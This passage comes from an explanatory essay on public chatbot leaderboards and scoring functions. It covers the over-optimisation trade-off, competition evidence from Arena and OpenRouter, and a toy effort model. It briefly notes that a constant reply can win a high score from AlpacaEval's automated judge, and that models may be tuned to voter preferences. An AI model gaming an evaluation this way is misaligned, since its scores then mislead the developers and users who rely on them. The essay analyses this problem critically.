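A public score may be better than none, even though every public score has weaknesses that entrants can study. Without a common score, developers choose their own tests and publish the flattering results, and a small team with a good chatbot has no cheap way to prove it. Publishing the scoring function also lets outsiders find its faults. Researchers could show that a constant reply gets a high score from AlpacaEval's judge because they could run the test themselves.

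Chen and colleagues credit public tests with driving much of the progress in machine learning, and cite evidence that programs that did well on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, also tended to do well on other collections of images. But entrants in such contests traditionally trained on the same data, while developers of language models usually choose their own, which gives them much more room for preparation that helps only on the test.

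The over-optimisation law also gives a reason to use an imperfect score at first. Optimising for such a score improves chatbots before it makes them worse, so even a crude score can help a lot while chatbots are still poor. The ConvAI2 organisers made the same argument for their automatic scores. As chatbots improve, the same score becomes less useful and eventually harmful, unless the organiser replaces it with a better one.

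There is some evidence that today's models really do improve under competition. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examined data from Arena and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind their rivals, but kept their particular strengths. More models clustered near the top, and usage spread across more developers.

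In their theory, developers can compete on one leaderboard without building the same model. In one example with two developers and two abilities, each developer is four times as productive as the other at a different ability, so each does best by investing only in its own strength. Developers with similar means of production tend to end up with similar models.

These results fit the idea that competition produces better and more varied chatbots, but they don't prove it. Arena's categories rest on users' votes, so models may have caught up partly because developers tuned them better to voters' preferences. The spread in usage is harder to explain that way, since people on OpenRouter choose models for their own work, although price and speed also affect their choice.

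A public score can also be worse than no score. In the effort example, the chatbot's quality stayed at 20 when there was a prize for the highest score and no limit on the trick. If A had ignored the contest and spent all 10 units on pleasing users, quality would have risen to 30.
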